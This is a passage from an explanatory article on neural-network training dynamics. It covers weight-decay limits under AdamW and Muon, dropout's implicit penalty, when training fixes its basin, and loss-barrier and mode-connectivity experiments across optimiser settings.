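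Granziol's own explanation is that large weights make the network very confident, and the usual classification loss is almost flat where the network is confidently right. This can also make a sharper solution have a wider angle. Take a single training example with input (1, 0) and loss ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the dot product of the input and a weight vector pointing in the same direction. The sharpness is 0.105 if the vector has length 2 and 0.0025 if it has length 6. Turning a vector of length r by an angle φ changes z to r cos φ. The loss reaches 1 at 106 degrees for the shorter vector and at 95 degrees for the longer one, because a more confident mistake has a higher loss. The shorter vector therefore has the wider angle despite being over 40 times sharper. With a threshold of 0.5, the longer vector has the wider angle, so this explanation depends on what counts as high loss.

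The experiments also differed in other ways. Random probes respond to more than the steepest direction, and the tunnel experiment used Adam, whereas Granziol used SGD to compare L2 penalties. A direct test would measure sharpness, angular width and weight length in the same trained networks.

### Upper limits on weight size

AdamW also limits how large individual weights can become. When a slope changes little from step to step, Adam's division turns it into approximately +1 or −1. The update is then

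w ← (1 − ηλ)w ± η = (1 − ηλ) · w + ηλ · (±1/λ).

The new weight is an average of 1/λ or −1/λ and the old weight, which counts for most of the average. A weight between −1/λ and 1/λ therefore stays in that range, and a weight outside it moves closer at every step. This is the same as the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard algorithm for minimising a function within fixed limits.

Xie and Li (2024) proved a corresponding result for full-batch AdamW in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*. If training converges, no final weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value, where λ is the weight decay coefficient, and no small change within these limits would lower the loss to first order. The theorem assumes that training converges, that the learning rate never increases, and that the sum of the learning rates over all steps grows without limit. It also assumes that AdamW averages squared gradients over at least as long a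 period as it averages gradients.

A larger λ gives a tighter limit. In the two-weight network, λ = 2 keeps both weights at or below 0.5, so ab is at most 0.25 and training can't reach any perfect solution. At λ = 0.1, a common value for language models, the limit is 10, which allows every perfect solution with a between 0.1 and 10. The weights in the language model GPT-2's matrices have a typical size of 0.02 at the start of training, so a limit of 10 probably excludes very little.

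The limit also doesn't determine which of the allowed solutions training reaches. While a and b are both positive, their slopes have the same sign, so the gradient step in the simplified update above moves them by the same amount. The decay multiplies a − b by 1 − ηλ at each update, which brings the weights near (1, 1), far inside a limit of 10.

Xie and Li tested the limit on a two-layer transformer trained with full batches, using λ = 1 and λ = 2. The largest weight approached the limits of 1 and 0.5 respectively. Under Adam without weight decay, it kept growing. At Adam's default averaging settings, the largest weight exceeded the limit. Their analysis predicts this when ηλ is too large compared with 1 − β₂, where β₂ sets how slowly Adam updates its average of squared gradients. In this test, ηλ was at least 0.003 and 1 − β₂ was 0.001. Ordinary language-model training has a much smaller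 ηλ. Xie and Li also expect weights to rarely reach the limit when gradients are very noisy, because noise increases the estimates Adam divides by, which shortens its steps.

With Muon, a newer optimiser, weight decay limits each weight matrix as a whole. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is its spectral norm. Muon sets all the singular values of each update to 1 before applying the learning rate. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, used the same averaging argument to show that decoupled weight decay then keeps the spectral norm of the weight matrix within 1/λ in the long run. They also proved convergence, which Xie and Li had assumed, under certain conditions, including a learning rate that falls towards zero.

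At the same λ, Muon's limit is much stricter than AdamW's. *LionMuon* (2026) notes that Muon's allowed set lies inside that of Lion, an optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount and has the same limit as AdamW. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with every entry equal to 1/λ satisfies the limit on individual weights, but its spectral norm is 1,000/λ. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in wide two-layer networks, the solutions that AdamW and Muon allow can overlap or be entirely separate, depending on the amount of weight decay.

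### What weight decay does in practice

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that weight decay helps mainly by changing the training dynamics. In one experiment they trained ResNet-18 image classifiers at high and low learning rates, then continued every run at the same low rate. Runs with the same weight-decay strength λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm, but those that started at a high rate had lower test error. The penalised loss was therefore the same in these runs and cannot explain the difference in test error.

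Their explanation relies on gradient noise. The usual classification loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and the slopes for individual examples shrink with it, so the noise dies out. Weight decay stops the growth. At a high learning rate the loss then levels off above zero, and the noise continues to push the weights towards flatter places. Weight decay would thus play the part that random labels play in the theory of label noise. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the average of the weights approaches a point with zero slope on

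L + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + ησ²‖J‖²,

where J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and σ measures the strength of the noise and depends on both η and λ.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced photograph collection, test error depended mainly on the product ηλ and was lowest near 0.005. The size of J fell steadily as the product rose, as the conjecture predicts. These results are for weights averaged over training. When the researchers lowered the learning rate instead of averaging, the final sizes of J followed the opposite trend. The researchers suggest that lowering the rate changes the noise and therefore the penalty, but the opposite trend leaves the conjecture less well supported for the usual way of training networks.

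Language models typically see each piece of text about once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap between training and test loss even without weight decay. Decay coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3 still gave a lower final training loss than no decay. They then trained the model without decay, adjusting the learning rate at each step so that η/‖θ‖ matched a run with decay. The loss followed the same curve, so weight decay affected the loss through the effective learning rate. The match required full numerical precision. In bfloat16, a less precise number format common in large-scale training, the adjusted runs diverged, and weight decay prevented divergence in other runs with longer texts.

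This is strong evidence against the weight-constraint account for models of this kind, because a run with larger weights did just as well. The two runs may still have reached different regions, since different weights can produce matching loss curves. D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no truly large-scale experiments.

### The penalty from dropout

Dropout adds a penalty that depends on the data. Take a linear model that predicts Σ wⱼxⱼ and uses a squared loss. Dropout sets each input to zero with probability p and divides the remaining inputs by 1 − p, which keeps their average unchanged. Each input is then multiplied by a random factor with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). Averaging the loss over these factors gives

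½(y − Σ wⱼxⱼ)² + ½ · p/(1 − p) · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ².

The second term is an L2 penalty on each weight, scaled by the mean square of that weight's input. The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.25 at a dropout rate of 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.9, so high rates penalise the weights heavily.

In a network with hidden units, dropout can favour some solutions that fit the data perfectly over others. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by ab + cd, with one product for each of two hidden units, and that the input and target are both 1. Dropout on the hidden units adds a penalty proportional to (ab)² + (cd)². This sum is 1 if the first unit produces the whole output (ab = 1, cd = 0), but ½ if the units contribute equally (ab = cd = ½), so dropout favours spreading the output across both units. The penalty is the same whether a and b are (1, 1) or (4, ¼), because it depends only on their product. An L2 penalty, by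 contrast, favours (1, 1), the flatter of the two.

In a deep network the penalty no longer has an exact simple form. For low dropout rates, expanding the loss to second order in the random factors gives an average extra loss of about

½ · p/(1 − p) · Σ hⱼ² · ∂²ℓ/∂hⱼ²,

where hⱼ is the output of hidden unit j. Dropout then penalises large outputs in places where the loss curves sharply with respect to them. This could help to explain why dropout widened the tunnels in 2019, but the approximation is rough at a rate of 0.5. Dropout also makes each step more random, which the average leaves out, so a wider region could equally reflect stronger gradient noise.

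There is less evidence that dropout changes which connected family training reaches. Yang and colleagues describe a proof that low-loss paths join networks that are stable under dropout, meaning roughly that the loss stays low when some hidden units are removed and the others rescaled. Solutions that spread the computation across units tend to have this property, so dropout should encourage it. However, Yang and colleagues also cite a proof that, in a theoretical limit, sufficiently wide networks have this property without dropout.

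## The view that the region is fixed early in training

On the early-commitment account, gradient noise, stability limits and weight decay matter mainly at the start of a run, while training can still move from one basin to another. After that, changing a setting moves the weights only within the basin they have reached.

### Splitting a run in two

Frankle and colleagues tested when in training the basin stops depending on chance. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with the same settings but different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They measured the classification error at 30 points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the error stayed flat, the copies had reached the same basin despite these differences. They averaged nine such comparisons for each value of k.

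| Network and data | Split after which the barrier vanishes | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 of 63,000 | 1.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 of 63,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Pass 18 through the data | 20% |

When the split came at step 0, the mixtures did no better than random guessing for every network except LeNet. The table uses test error. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 took longer to settle and Inception-v3 did not settle within the range of k studied, so "early" overstates how soon the ImageNet networks settle.

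Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The results barely changed. Smaller steps cannot explain the pattern in these two networks either, because the learning rate stayed at 0.1 until step 32,000.

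The learning-rate schedule seems to affect when the basin becomes fixed. Frankle and colleagues pruned VGG-16 to 1.5 per cent of its weights and retrained the remaining weights from their original starting values. With the usual schedule, pruned copies trained on different data orders reached separate basins and 90.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the full network. When the learning rate instead rose gradually to the same peak of 0.1 over the first 30,000 steps (warm-up), the pruned copies reached a single basin and 93.2 per cent accuracy.

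The two copies always share their settings, so the experiment measures sensitivity to data order and doesn't test whether a different learning rate would lead to a different basin. It also tests only linear connectivity, and Frankle and colleagues expected curved low-loss paths to join all of their networks. Copies in the same basin can still differ, since Di Carlo and colleagues found that a bump in sharpness remains between them after the barrier in loss has disappeared.

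### How small a change is enough

Different data orders disturb training at every step. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead disturbed it only once. They trained two copies of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the same batches in the same order, slightly changed one copy's weights at a chosen step, and then continued both runs. Without this change, the copies would have finished with identical weights.

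At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01 per cent of their initial size was enough to produce a large loss barrier between the finished networks. Changing a single weight was also enough, even though hardware alone introduces larger differences between runs. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training, at about step 125 of 25,000. By the halfway point, only a change of 10 per cent still produced a barrier.

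Training therefore becomes gradually less sensitive to disturbances. After the step that Frankle and colleagues identified for each network, data order no longer disturbs the weights enough to change which basin training reaches, but a larger disturbance still can.

The barriers do not seem to come from hidden units exchanging places. Matching the units of the two copies did not lower the barriers at all, though a better matching method might. When the barrier between the copies was higher, their internal representations of the same images also differed more. The comparison with the butterfly effect is loose, because the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, as a small difference does in a chaotic system.

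Extending the warm-up from 2 to 20 per cent of the run reduced this sensitivity, as did using a wider and shallower network, but combining the two did not remove the barriers caused by changes made at the start. Using Adam increased the sensitivity. The paper is inconsistent about batch size and weight decay. According to the main text, larger batches make training less sensitive and weight decay makes it more so, but an appendix reports the opposite for both. Earlier experiments that Kwok and colleagues cite agree with the main text about batch size, but the effect of weight decay remains unclear.

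Networks that have already learned one task are usually far less sensitive to small changes in their weights when they train on another. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned two copies on CIFAR-10, changing the weights of one copy near the start of fine-tuning. Changes of up to 1 per cent left no measurable barrier between the copies. Networks in the same basin can still have very different weights, as these copies finished 39.4 apart after a change of 0.001 per cent and 40.4 apart after a change of 1 per cent.

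Longer pre-training can make a model less stable. On two of the language tasks that Kwok and colleagues tried, fine-tuning the language model BERT produced larger barriers from the final checkpoint, at 2 million steps, than from checkpoints at 20,000 and 200,000 steps. Longer pre-training also made OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, more sensitive when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They suggest that the models may have overfitted their original training data, but they did not test this.

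### Switching off the noise

These experiments establish when small disturbances stop changing the basin, but not whether noise leads to better basins before then. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing the noise at successive times. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST with SGD, using a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 50. From a series of checkpoints, they continued training with full-batch gradient descent, which has no random component and should carry the weights down within whichever basin they already occupy. Keskar and colleagues had done something similar in 2016 by switching to large batches partway through training.

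The straight line or the distance between two endpoints can be misleading when their hidden units are in a different order, so Yang and colleagues compared the networks' mistakes. If E₁ and E₂ are the sets of test images that two endpoints misclassify, their similarity is

|E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|,

the number of mistakes in common divided by the number that at least one of them makes. Two endpoints with 200 mistakes each, 150 of them in common, have a similarity of 150/250, or 0.6. The freezing time is the earliest checkpoint from which all later endpoints, compared with one another, have a similarity above a chosen threshold. In most of the settings tested, this came no later than the point at which the network first classified every training image correctly.

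When the switch came before the freezing time, the endpoints could differ substantially in the mistakes they made. Later switches led to flatter endpoints with lower test loss, but both measures changed much less after the freezing time. Yang and colleagues measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. The trend was the same when averaged over 20 runs.

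They then repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, running each combination 20 times from the same starting weights. The freezing time, multiplied by the learning rate, rose with the noise scale η/B. Multiplying by the learning rate converts a number of steps into a rough measure of distance travelled. If a tenfold higher learning rate doubles this quantity, freezing happens after a fifth as many steps. Noisier settings also led to flatter endpoints that were more widely scattered across repeated runs.

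Some of the rise in flatness may come from rebalancing weights between layers rather than from moves between valleys. Because the network has ReLU units, rebalancing can make it flatter without changing its function, as happens when the two-weight network moves from (4, ¼) to (1, 1). Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that rebalancing affects all the full-batch continuations similarly. But a later switch also gives the noisy phase more time to rebalance the weights. Rebalancing cannot explain why the early endpoints make different mistakes, so the network probably did move between distinct solutions, but it is uncertain how much of the flattening came from those moves.

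The similarity among late endpoints is also weaker evidence than the equivalent result from Frankle and colleagues. Checkpoints late in a run already have low loss, so full-batch training may barely move them. The resulting networks would then make similar mistakes whether or not a barrier confined them.

### Why more noise could lead to flatter valleys

Yang and colleagues explain their results with a model that has two valleys of equal depth, one flatter than the other. As training proceeds, both valleys become flatter and the barrier between them grows. The gradient noise is proportional to the curvature, so the sharper valley has a higher effective temperature, and the weights escape from it more easily. Apart from a modest constant factor, the odds of being in the flatter valley while the weights can still cross are

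exp(ΔL/T_flat − ΔL/T_sharp),

where ΔL is the height of the barrier and each temperature T is the noise strength multiplied by the valley's curvature.

Suppose the flatter valley has half the curvature of the sharper one, and the barrier is 8 times T_flat, or 4 times T_sharp. The odds of being in the flatter valley are then e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Doubling the noise doubles both temperatures and cuts the odds to e², or about 7 to 1. More noise therefore makes the flatter valley less likely at any given moment, which is the opposite of what happened in the network.

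In the model, timing resolves this. Crossings stop once the barrier is too high for the noise, and stronger noise delays that point until the barrier is higher and the valleys are flatter. With a twofold difference in curvature, the paper's approximation makes the odds when crossings stop proportional to the square root of the noise strength, so doubling the noise would raise them from 55 to about 77. The delay more than offsets the loss of selectivity, but the net gain is modest.

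The equilibrium calculation in the gradient-noise account gives the odds of ending in each region after unlimited training. On this view, the weights stop crossing between regions at a finite time. They cross while the barriers are still low, so the objection that jumps over high barriers take too long does not apply.

Yang and colleagues argue that the stability account does not explain this bias, because the bias arises even when every valley is stable. This holds in the model, where both valleys are stable by design. It is harder to establish for the network, because higher learning rates and smaller batches also make fewer solutions stable, so instability may have caused some of the moves on the grid.

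The experiment is also small. Test accuracy hardly varied across the settings. The best of the 20 runs improved with more noise, but greater scatter would raise the best result even if the average stayed the same. Yang and colleagues also report results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but most of their evidence comes from a task on which almost any setting works well.

### The break-even point

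In *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020) conjectured that the settings used early in training, before what they called the break-even point, determine the curvature along the rest of the run. In their model, sharpness rises from the start of training until steps along the steepest direction become unstable, which marks the break-even point. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes this happen earlier and at a lower sharpness, and in the model, training never enters sharper regions afterwards.

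In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked at 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211 with a learning rate of 0.01, not far above the 2/η values of 20 and 200. The variation among single-example gradients also peaked lower when the learning rate was higher or the batch smaller, with a total of 5.6 for batches of 10 and 10.9 for batches of 100. Both quantities peaked when the network classified about 60 per cent of its training images correctly. The learning rate had the same effect on gradient variation in a larger image classifier trained on ImageNet and in BERT during fine-tuning.

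These results show that curvature responds to the settings early in training. They don't show that it stays fixed afterwards, because the runs differed in learning rate both before and after the break-even point. In the full-batch runs of Cohen and colleagues, sharpness rose again after a cut in the learning rate. This suggests that sharpness follows the current rate, even in a network whose basin may have stopped changing long before. A setting could lose its influence over the basin early and still affect the width of the solution until the end of the run.

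### Which initial learning rates lead to good regions

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues examined how the initial learning rate affects which solutions later training can reach (*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, 2024). They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a constant rate, then either continued at a low rate or averaged the weights of five checkpoints. To keep the effective learning rate constant too, they made all trainable weights scale-invariant and fixed their overall norm.

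| Initial learning rate | Behaviour during the first phase | Result of continuing at different low rates |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Converges to a minimum | A much higher second rate moves training to a different, better minimum |
| Slightly above the limit for convergence | Loss levels off above its minimum | Equally good solutions, close in angle and linearly connected |
| Higher still | Loss levels off higher | Worse solutions, increasingly far apart and eventually separated by barriers |
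| Highest | No better than guessing | Behaves much like restarting from a random point |

Learning rates just above the convergence limit produced better networks than any constant low rate did. Sadrtdinov and colleagues picture the weights bouncing between the walls of a bowl with a basin of good solutions at the bottom. Training can therefore find a basin well before it converges there, as the splitting experiments also suggest.

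Given the other rows, it is hard to argue that the network commits to a basin after a fixed number of steps. At the higher rates, the second learning rate still influenced which basin training ended in, even after a long first phase. At low rates, the network had converged, but a large increase in the rate could push it out of its minimum. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found a large angle and a barrier between the old and new solutions. A basin that is fixed for one learning rate may therefore not be fixed for a higher one. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also report that gradually lowering the rate from the higher range through the favourable one recovers much of the lost quality.

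The initial learning rate may also matter because it affects what the network learns first. Sadrtdinov and colleagues summarise a line of theoretical work which finds that, in artificial tasks, low learning rates let a network learn complicated patterns, so starting with a high rate and lowering it after the network has learned the simple patterns helps to avoid overfitting. One paper in this line of work, *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training Neural Networks* (2019), gives a proof involving inputs of the form z − ζ, z and z + ζ, where the network's output has to be positive for z and negative for the other two. No linear function can do this, because its value at z is the average of its values at the other two points.

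This explanation does not require a barrier between regions. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found some support for it, since networks that began training in the favourable range relied on fewer input features, mostly those relevant to the task. Early settings could have lasting effects because they determine which features the network builds on, and differences in those features may cause the barriers between finished networks.

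### Weight decay at different times

In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained ResNet-18 and another convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. They switched weight decay, a penalty on large weights, on or off partway through, and found that it matters most early in training. This is the opposite of what we would expect if weight decay worked by changing which solutions are minima, because its effect should then be greatest at the end, when the weights settle.

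Stopping weight decay after about 100 passes through the training data did not reduce test accuracy. Starting it only after 50 passes raised the ResNet's test error from 5 to 7 per cent, about the same as never using it. Applying it only during the first 50 passes worked almost as well as using it throughout. The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and without normalisation layers, so the effect does not depend only on scale-invariant weights.

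The weights were still able to change after each switch, as their length changed noticeably, but test accuracy did not improve. In a two-dimensional projection, runs in which weight decay stopped after 25 or 50 passes ended in different areas, while those in which it stopped after 75 or more ended near one another. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that regularisation steers training, early on, towards regions containing many equally good solutions. The evidence for a change of basin is indirect, because a two-dimensional projection cannot show whether barriers separate the areas.

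The learning-rate schedule accounts for at least part of the timing. The rate fell by 3 per cent with each pass, and the amount by which weight decay shrank the weights at each step fell in proportion. About 78 per cent of the total shrinking therefore happened in the first 50 passes and less than 5 per cent in the last 100, so switching off weight decay after 100 passes removed very little of the shrinking. A schedule that lowered the rate in a few large steps gave similar results, but that schedule also concentrates the shrinking near the start. A control with a constant learning rate was inconclusive because the network did not converge.

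Data augmentation, which trains on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, had no comparably sharp critical period. A 50-pass window of augmentation had roughly the same benefit whenever it occurred in training, though in networks without normalisation layers it mattered most in the middle. The strength of augmentation does not depend on the learning rate as weight decay's does, which is another reason to suspect that the learning-rate schedule explains some of the difference between the two.

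### Consequences for schedules

The evidence favours starting at a learning rate slightly too high for convergence and lowering it once training has reached a good basin. The high-rate phase has to be long enough, and the loss is a poor guide to when it can end, because it may stop falling while the network is still improving in other ways. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) reports better test loss and sparser features when the high-rate phase lasts longer. With small steps, the early and middle layers of a ResNet-18 stayed close to their random starting weights.

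Yang and colleagues recommend using learning-rate and batch-size schedules to control when the basin becomes fixed. This suggests starting with small batches and switching to larger ones later, when they can speed up training on parallel hardware with less risk of changing the outcome. Keskar and colleagues' batch-switching experiment fits this advice. Weight decay should be on from the start, although a run with a constant learning rate may need it for longer than Golatkar and colleagues' experiments suggest.

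The best time to split a training run into copies depends on how the copies will be used. For weight averaging, the split should come after the basin is fixed, and neither copy should then train at a much higher learning rate. For an ensemble, an earlier split is better because the copies' predictions will differ more. Kwok and colleagues perturbed one copy of a ResNet-20 and found that the pair's combined predictions became more accurate as the copies' representations moved further apart. They did not see this trend when they fine-tuned image transformers on CIFAR-100.

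## Whether different settings lead to separate families of solutions

Two trained networks belong to separate families, at a given loss level, only if every continuous path between them rises above that level. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found a barrier on the straight line between a network's old minimum and the one it reached after a large increase in the learning rate, but a curve may go round that barrier, so the two solutions may still belong to the same family. A stricter test for belonging to the same family allows only the straight line. Another allows curves but requires every network on them to meet a condition that the optimiser imposes on its own solutions, such as AdamW's limit on the size of each weight.

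Independent runs usually reach solutions with a loss barrier on the straight line between them, even when their settings are identical. To attribute a barrier to different settings, researchers would have to show that it is higher than the barrier that new starting weights or a new data order produces with the settings unchanged.

The order of the hidden units also affects the search for a low-loss curve between two networks. In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) found better curves when they matched the two networks' units before searching, so a search without this step may miss the best curve.

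### Curves between networks trained differently

In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018), Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues trained a reference VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, then trained six variants that each changed one choice.

| Choice | Reference network | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 100 | 4,000 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum of 0.9 | Adam, with a different learning rate |
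| Learning-rate schedule | 0.05, divided by 5 after 60, 120 and 160 passes | Linear decay |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| Variance of the starting weights | Standard | Three times the standard |
| Data augmentation | Random cropping | None |

The larger batch reduces the noise scale by a factor of 40, and the weaker weight decay shrinks the weights 100 times more slowly. Gotmare and colleagues connected each variant to the reference network with Garipov's method, using two straight segments with an adjustable bend between them instead of a smooth arc.

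The search succeeded for all six pairs within a few passes. The paper describes every network on the curves as generalising "almost as well" as the two ends, though it plots their accuracies without giving a table. These networks tended to overfit, reaching low training loss but doing somewhat worse on new images. Since all six curves meet at the reference network, a low-loss path also joins any two of the variants.

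For this network, none of the six changes led to a separate family of solutions. The experiment covers one architecture on one dataset, and VGG-16 has far more weights than it needs to fit CIFAR-10. The search also did not account for curvature, and the results of Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that gradient noise might keep training from moving from one end to the other.

Gotmare and colleagues also studied changes of learning rate within a run. In one schedule, the rate repeatedly fell from 0.05 almost to zero and then jumped back, with these restarts after 10, 30, 70 and 150 passes through the training data. They compared snapshots of the network taken just before the last three restarts. Along the straight line from each of the first two snapshots to the third, the training loss rose well above its value at either end. They found no such barriers between snapshots from a run whose learning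 rate only fell.

Low-loss curves also joined the snapshots from the restarted run. Gotmare and colleagues concluded that restarts move the weights over loss barriers, but that calling this an escape from one local minimum to another may oversimplify it.

The barrier also depended on the data used to measure it. Between the snapshots at 70 and 150 passes, training loss was higher than at either end, but validation loss was lower. This may be why averaging the weights of several snapshots often improves accuracy on new data.

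### Optimisers and straight-line barriers

In *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues looked for the settings that create straight-line barriers, starting with the simplest possible networks. The two networks in each pair had the same initial weights and settings but were trained on the data in different orders. The researchers measured classification error at 11 points on the line between the trained networks and counted a barrier as low if the error rose by less than two percentage points.

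They first used MNIST to train linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no non-linear units. The table gives the rise in test error, in percentage points, for a batch size of 1,024.

| Layers | SGD, rate 0.01 | SGD, rate 0.1 | Adam, rate 0.001 | Adam, rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 47.74 |
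| 8 | 0.06 | Unstable | 73.78 | 68.22 |

The layers of a linear network multiply together into a single matrix, and the loss is a convex function of that matrix. On a straight line between two such matrices, the loss never exceeds the higher of its values at the two ends. The barriers under Adam must therefore come from how each network divides its matrix among its layers, as with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the two-weight network. This means a large barrier can separate networks that compute nearly the same function.

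Altıntaş and colleagues then used a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. With SGD, the barrier in test error was at most 0.05 points, even at the higher learning rate. With Adam, it was 0.06 points at the lower rate and 2.86 at the higher one. Raising Adam's learning rate gradually over the first 10 of 200 passes reduced the barrier from 2.86 to 0.23 points, which fits the early-commitment account.

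The paper reports that batch size, momentum, weight decay and a cosine schedule made little difference in preliminary tests. Under Adam, though, batch size had some effect. In the two-layer linear network at the higher learning rate, the barrier was 1.30 points with batches of 1,024 and 0.11 with batches of 30,000, although both barriers count as low.

These results support the limited claim that Adam at a high learning rate lets data order drive two runs further apart. Kwok and colleagues, including Altıntaş, later found the same greater sensitivity under Adam in a larger network. But both networks in every pair had the same settings, so the experiments don't show whether an SGD run and an Adam run from the same starting weights would end in the same basin, or whether any barrier between them would be higher than the one between two Adam runs.

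### Noise, model size and the quality of the data

In their 2021 taxonomy of loss landscapes, Yang and colleagues mapped the conditions under which even curved paths fail to connect solutions at low loss. One axis of their diagram is the amount of noise in training, which they usually varied through the batch size. The other is model size, or sometimes the quantity or quality of the data. In the standard version, they trained ResNet-18 models of many widths on CIFAR-10, with a constant learning rate of 0.05 and five runs for each combination of width and batch size.

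They searched for a smooth curve between pairs of runs and scored it as

½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] − L(θ*),

where L is the training error, in per cent, and θ* is the network on the curve whose error differs most from the average of the two ends. If both ends have an error of 1 per cent and θ* has 6 per cent, the score is −5, which indicates a barrier. If the ends have 20 per cent and θ* has 12, the score is +8, which means that training stopped at poor solutions. A score near zero indicates a flat curve.

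They also measured how similarly two networks respond to 640 blends of training images. For each network, they made a table of how alike its outputs were for every pair of blends. The similarity score compares the two tables and equals 1 when they match.

| Phase | Where it occurs | Training loss | Curvature | Connectivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Narrow networks, high noise | High | High | Negative |
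| II | Wide networks, high noise | High | High | Positive |
| III | Narrow networks, low noise | Near zero | Low | Negative |
| IV | Wide networks, low noise | Near zero | Low | Near zero |

Training loss falls more than tenfold from phases I and II to phases III and IV. Phase IV is divided into IV-A, where the networks' outputs differ noticeably, and IV-B, where they are more alike. The change between these two parts is gradual, whereas the other boundaries are fairly sharp.

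The curvature column shows that the noisiest runs ended in the sharpest places. This need not contradict the gradient-noise account, because those runs used a constant learning rate and never settled, so their curvature was measured well above the bottom of the valley. When Yang and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through training, larger batches did lead to higher curvature within phase IV-A, as Keskar and colleagues had found.

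Varying the learning rate or weight decay instead of batch size produced much the same diagram. When the learning rate increased in proportion to the batch size, connectivity and curvature hardly changed across batch sizes.

Connectivity depended strongly on width. The narrowest networks had barriers in the middle of their curves, so Gotmare and colleagues' curves may not succeed in much smaller models. Networks trained on larger datasets had to be wider to stay connected. Incorrect labels made connectivity worse, but random noise in the images did not. In transformers trained to translate 4,000 German sentences into English, barriers remained even at the largest width tested, an embedding size of 512.

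Some of these barriers may result from the search method, which used a curve with a single adjustable point, checked the error at five positions and did not first match the hidden units of the two networks. A more flexible curve gave similar results for the image classifiers, but matching the units might have mattered more for the transformers.

The similarity scores show that networks joined by a flat curve can still differ in their outputs, as they do in phase IV-A. Within phase IV, more noise, greater width and more training data made independently trained networks more alike. A setting can therefore change how varied the solutions are without separating them into families.

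Yang and colleagues also compared the best test accuracy at each width with and without learning-rate decay. Decay helped most near the width at which barriers disappear. They suggest that a high initial rate lets training explore, and that exploration helps most when the landscape is almost connected. The settings would then matter most for models of intermediate width, though the comparison does not show which solutions the high rate let training reach. As in the experiments on Adam, both networks in each pair had the same settings.

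### Solutions within an optimiser's limits

Weight decay with coefficient λ sets a limit of 1/λ on the size of each weight under AdamW and on each matrix's spectral norm under Muon. Zhang and colleagues studied paths that stay within these limits. They proved that if a two-layer ReLU network can fit its training data exactly and is wide enough, all the zero-loss solutions within one optimiser's limit form a connected set.

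The proof for Muon begins by merging hidden units. If two units respond to the same training inputs and have outgoing weights of the same sign, one can gradually replace both without changing the network's output on those inputs. For example, two units with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 together multiply a positive input by 2, and so does a single unit with both weights at √2. The merger does not increase either layer's spectral norm. If P is the number of different groups of training inputs that a unit can respond to, at most 2P units remain active once all possible mergers are complete. A network with a width of at least 4P therefore has at least half its units free.

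Now take two solutions, A and B, reduced in this way, and move B's active units into positions that A leaves free. Multiply all of A's weights by √(1 − t) and all of B's by √t, then increase t from 0 to 1. A unit's contribution is proportional to its incoming weights times its outgoing weight, so the outputs on the training data are

(1 − t)y + ty = y

throughout, where y stands for the correct answers. The squared norm of each layer is at most the corresponding average of A's and B's squared norms, so the path never breaks the limit.

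Merging units can produce weights of √2, which break AdamW's limit when that limit is 1. For AdamW, Zhang and colleagues therefore first set the active outgoing weights to the limit and make units that do the same job identical, then reduce the number of these units as far as the limit allows. They prove that some finite width is enough but give no formula for it.

For Muon, the theorem requires very wide networks. A hundred training inputs with three features each generally allow about 9,900 groups, so the required width is about 40,000 hidden units. For realistic images it would be vastly larger. The theorem gives a sufficient width, and much narrower networks may also be connected.

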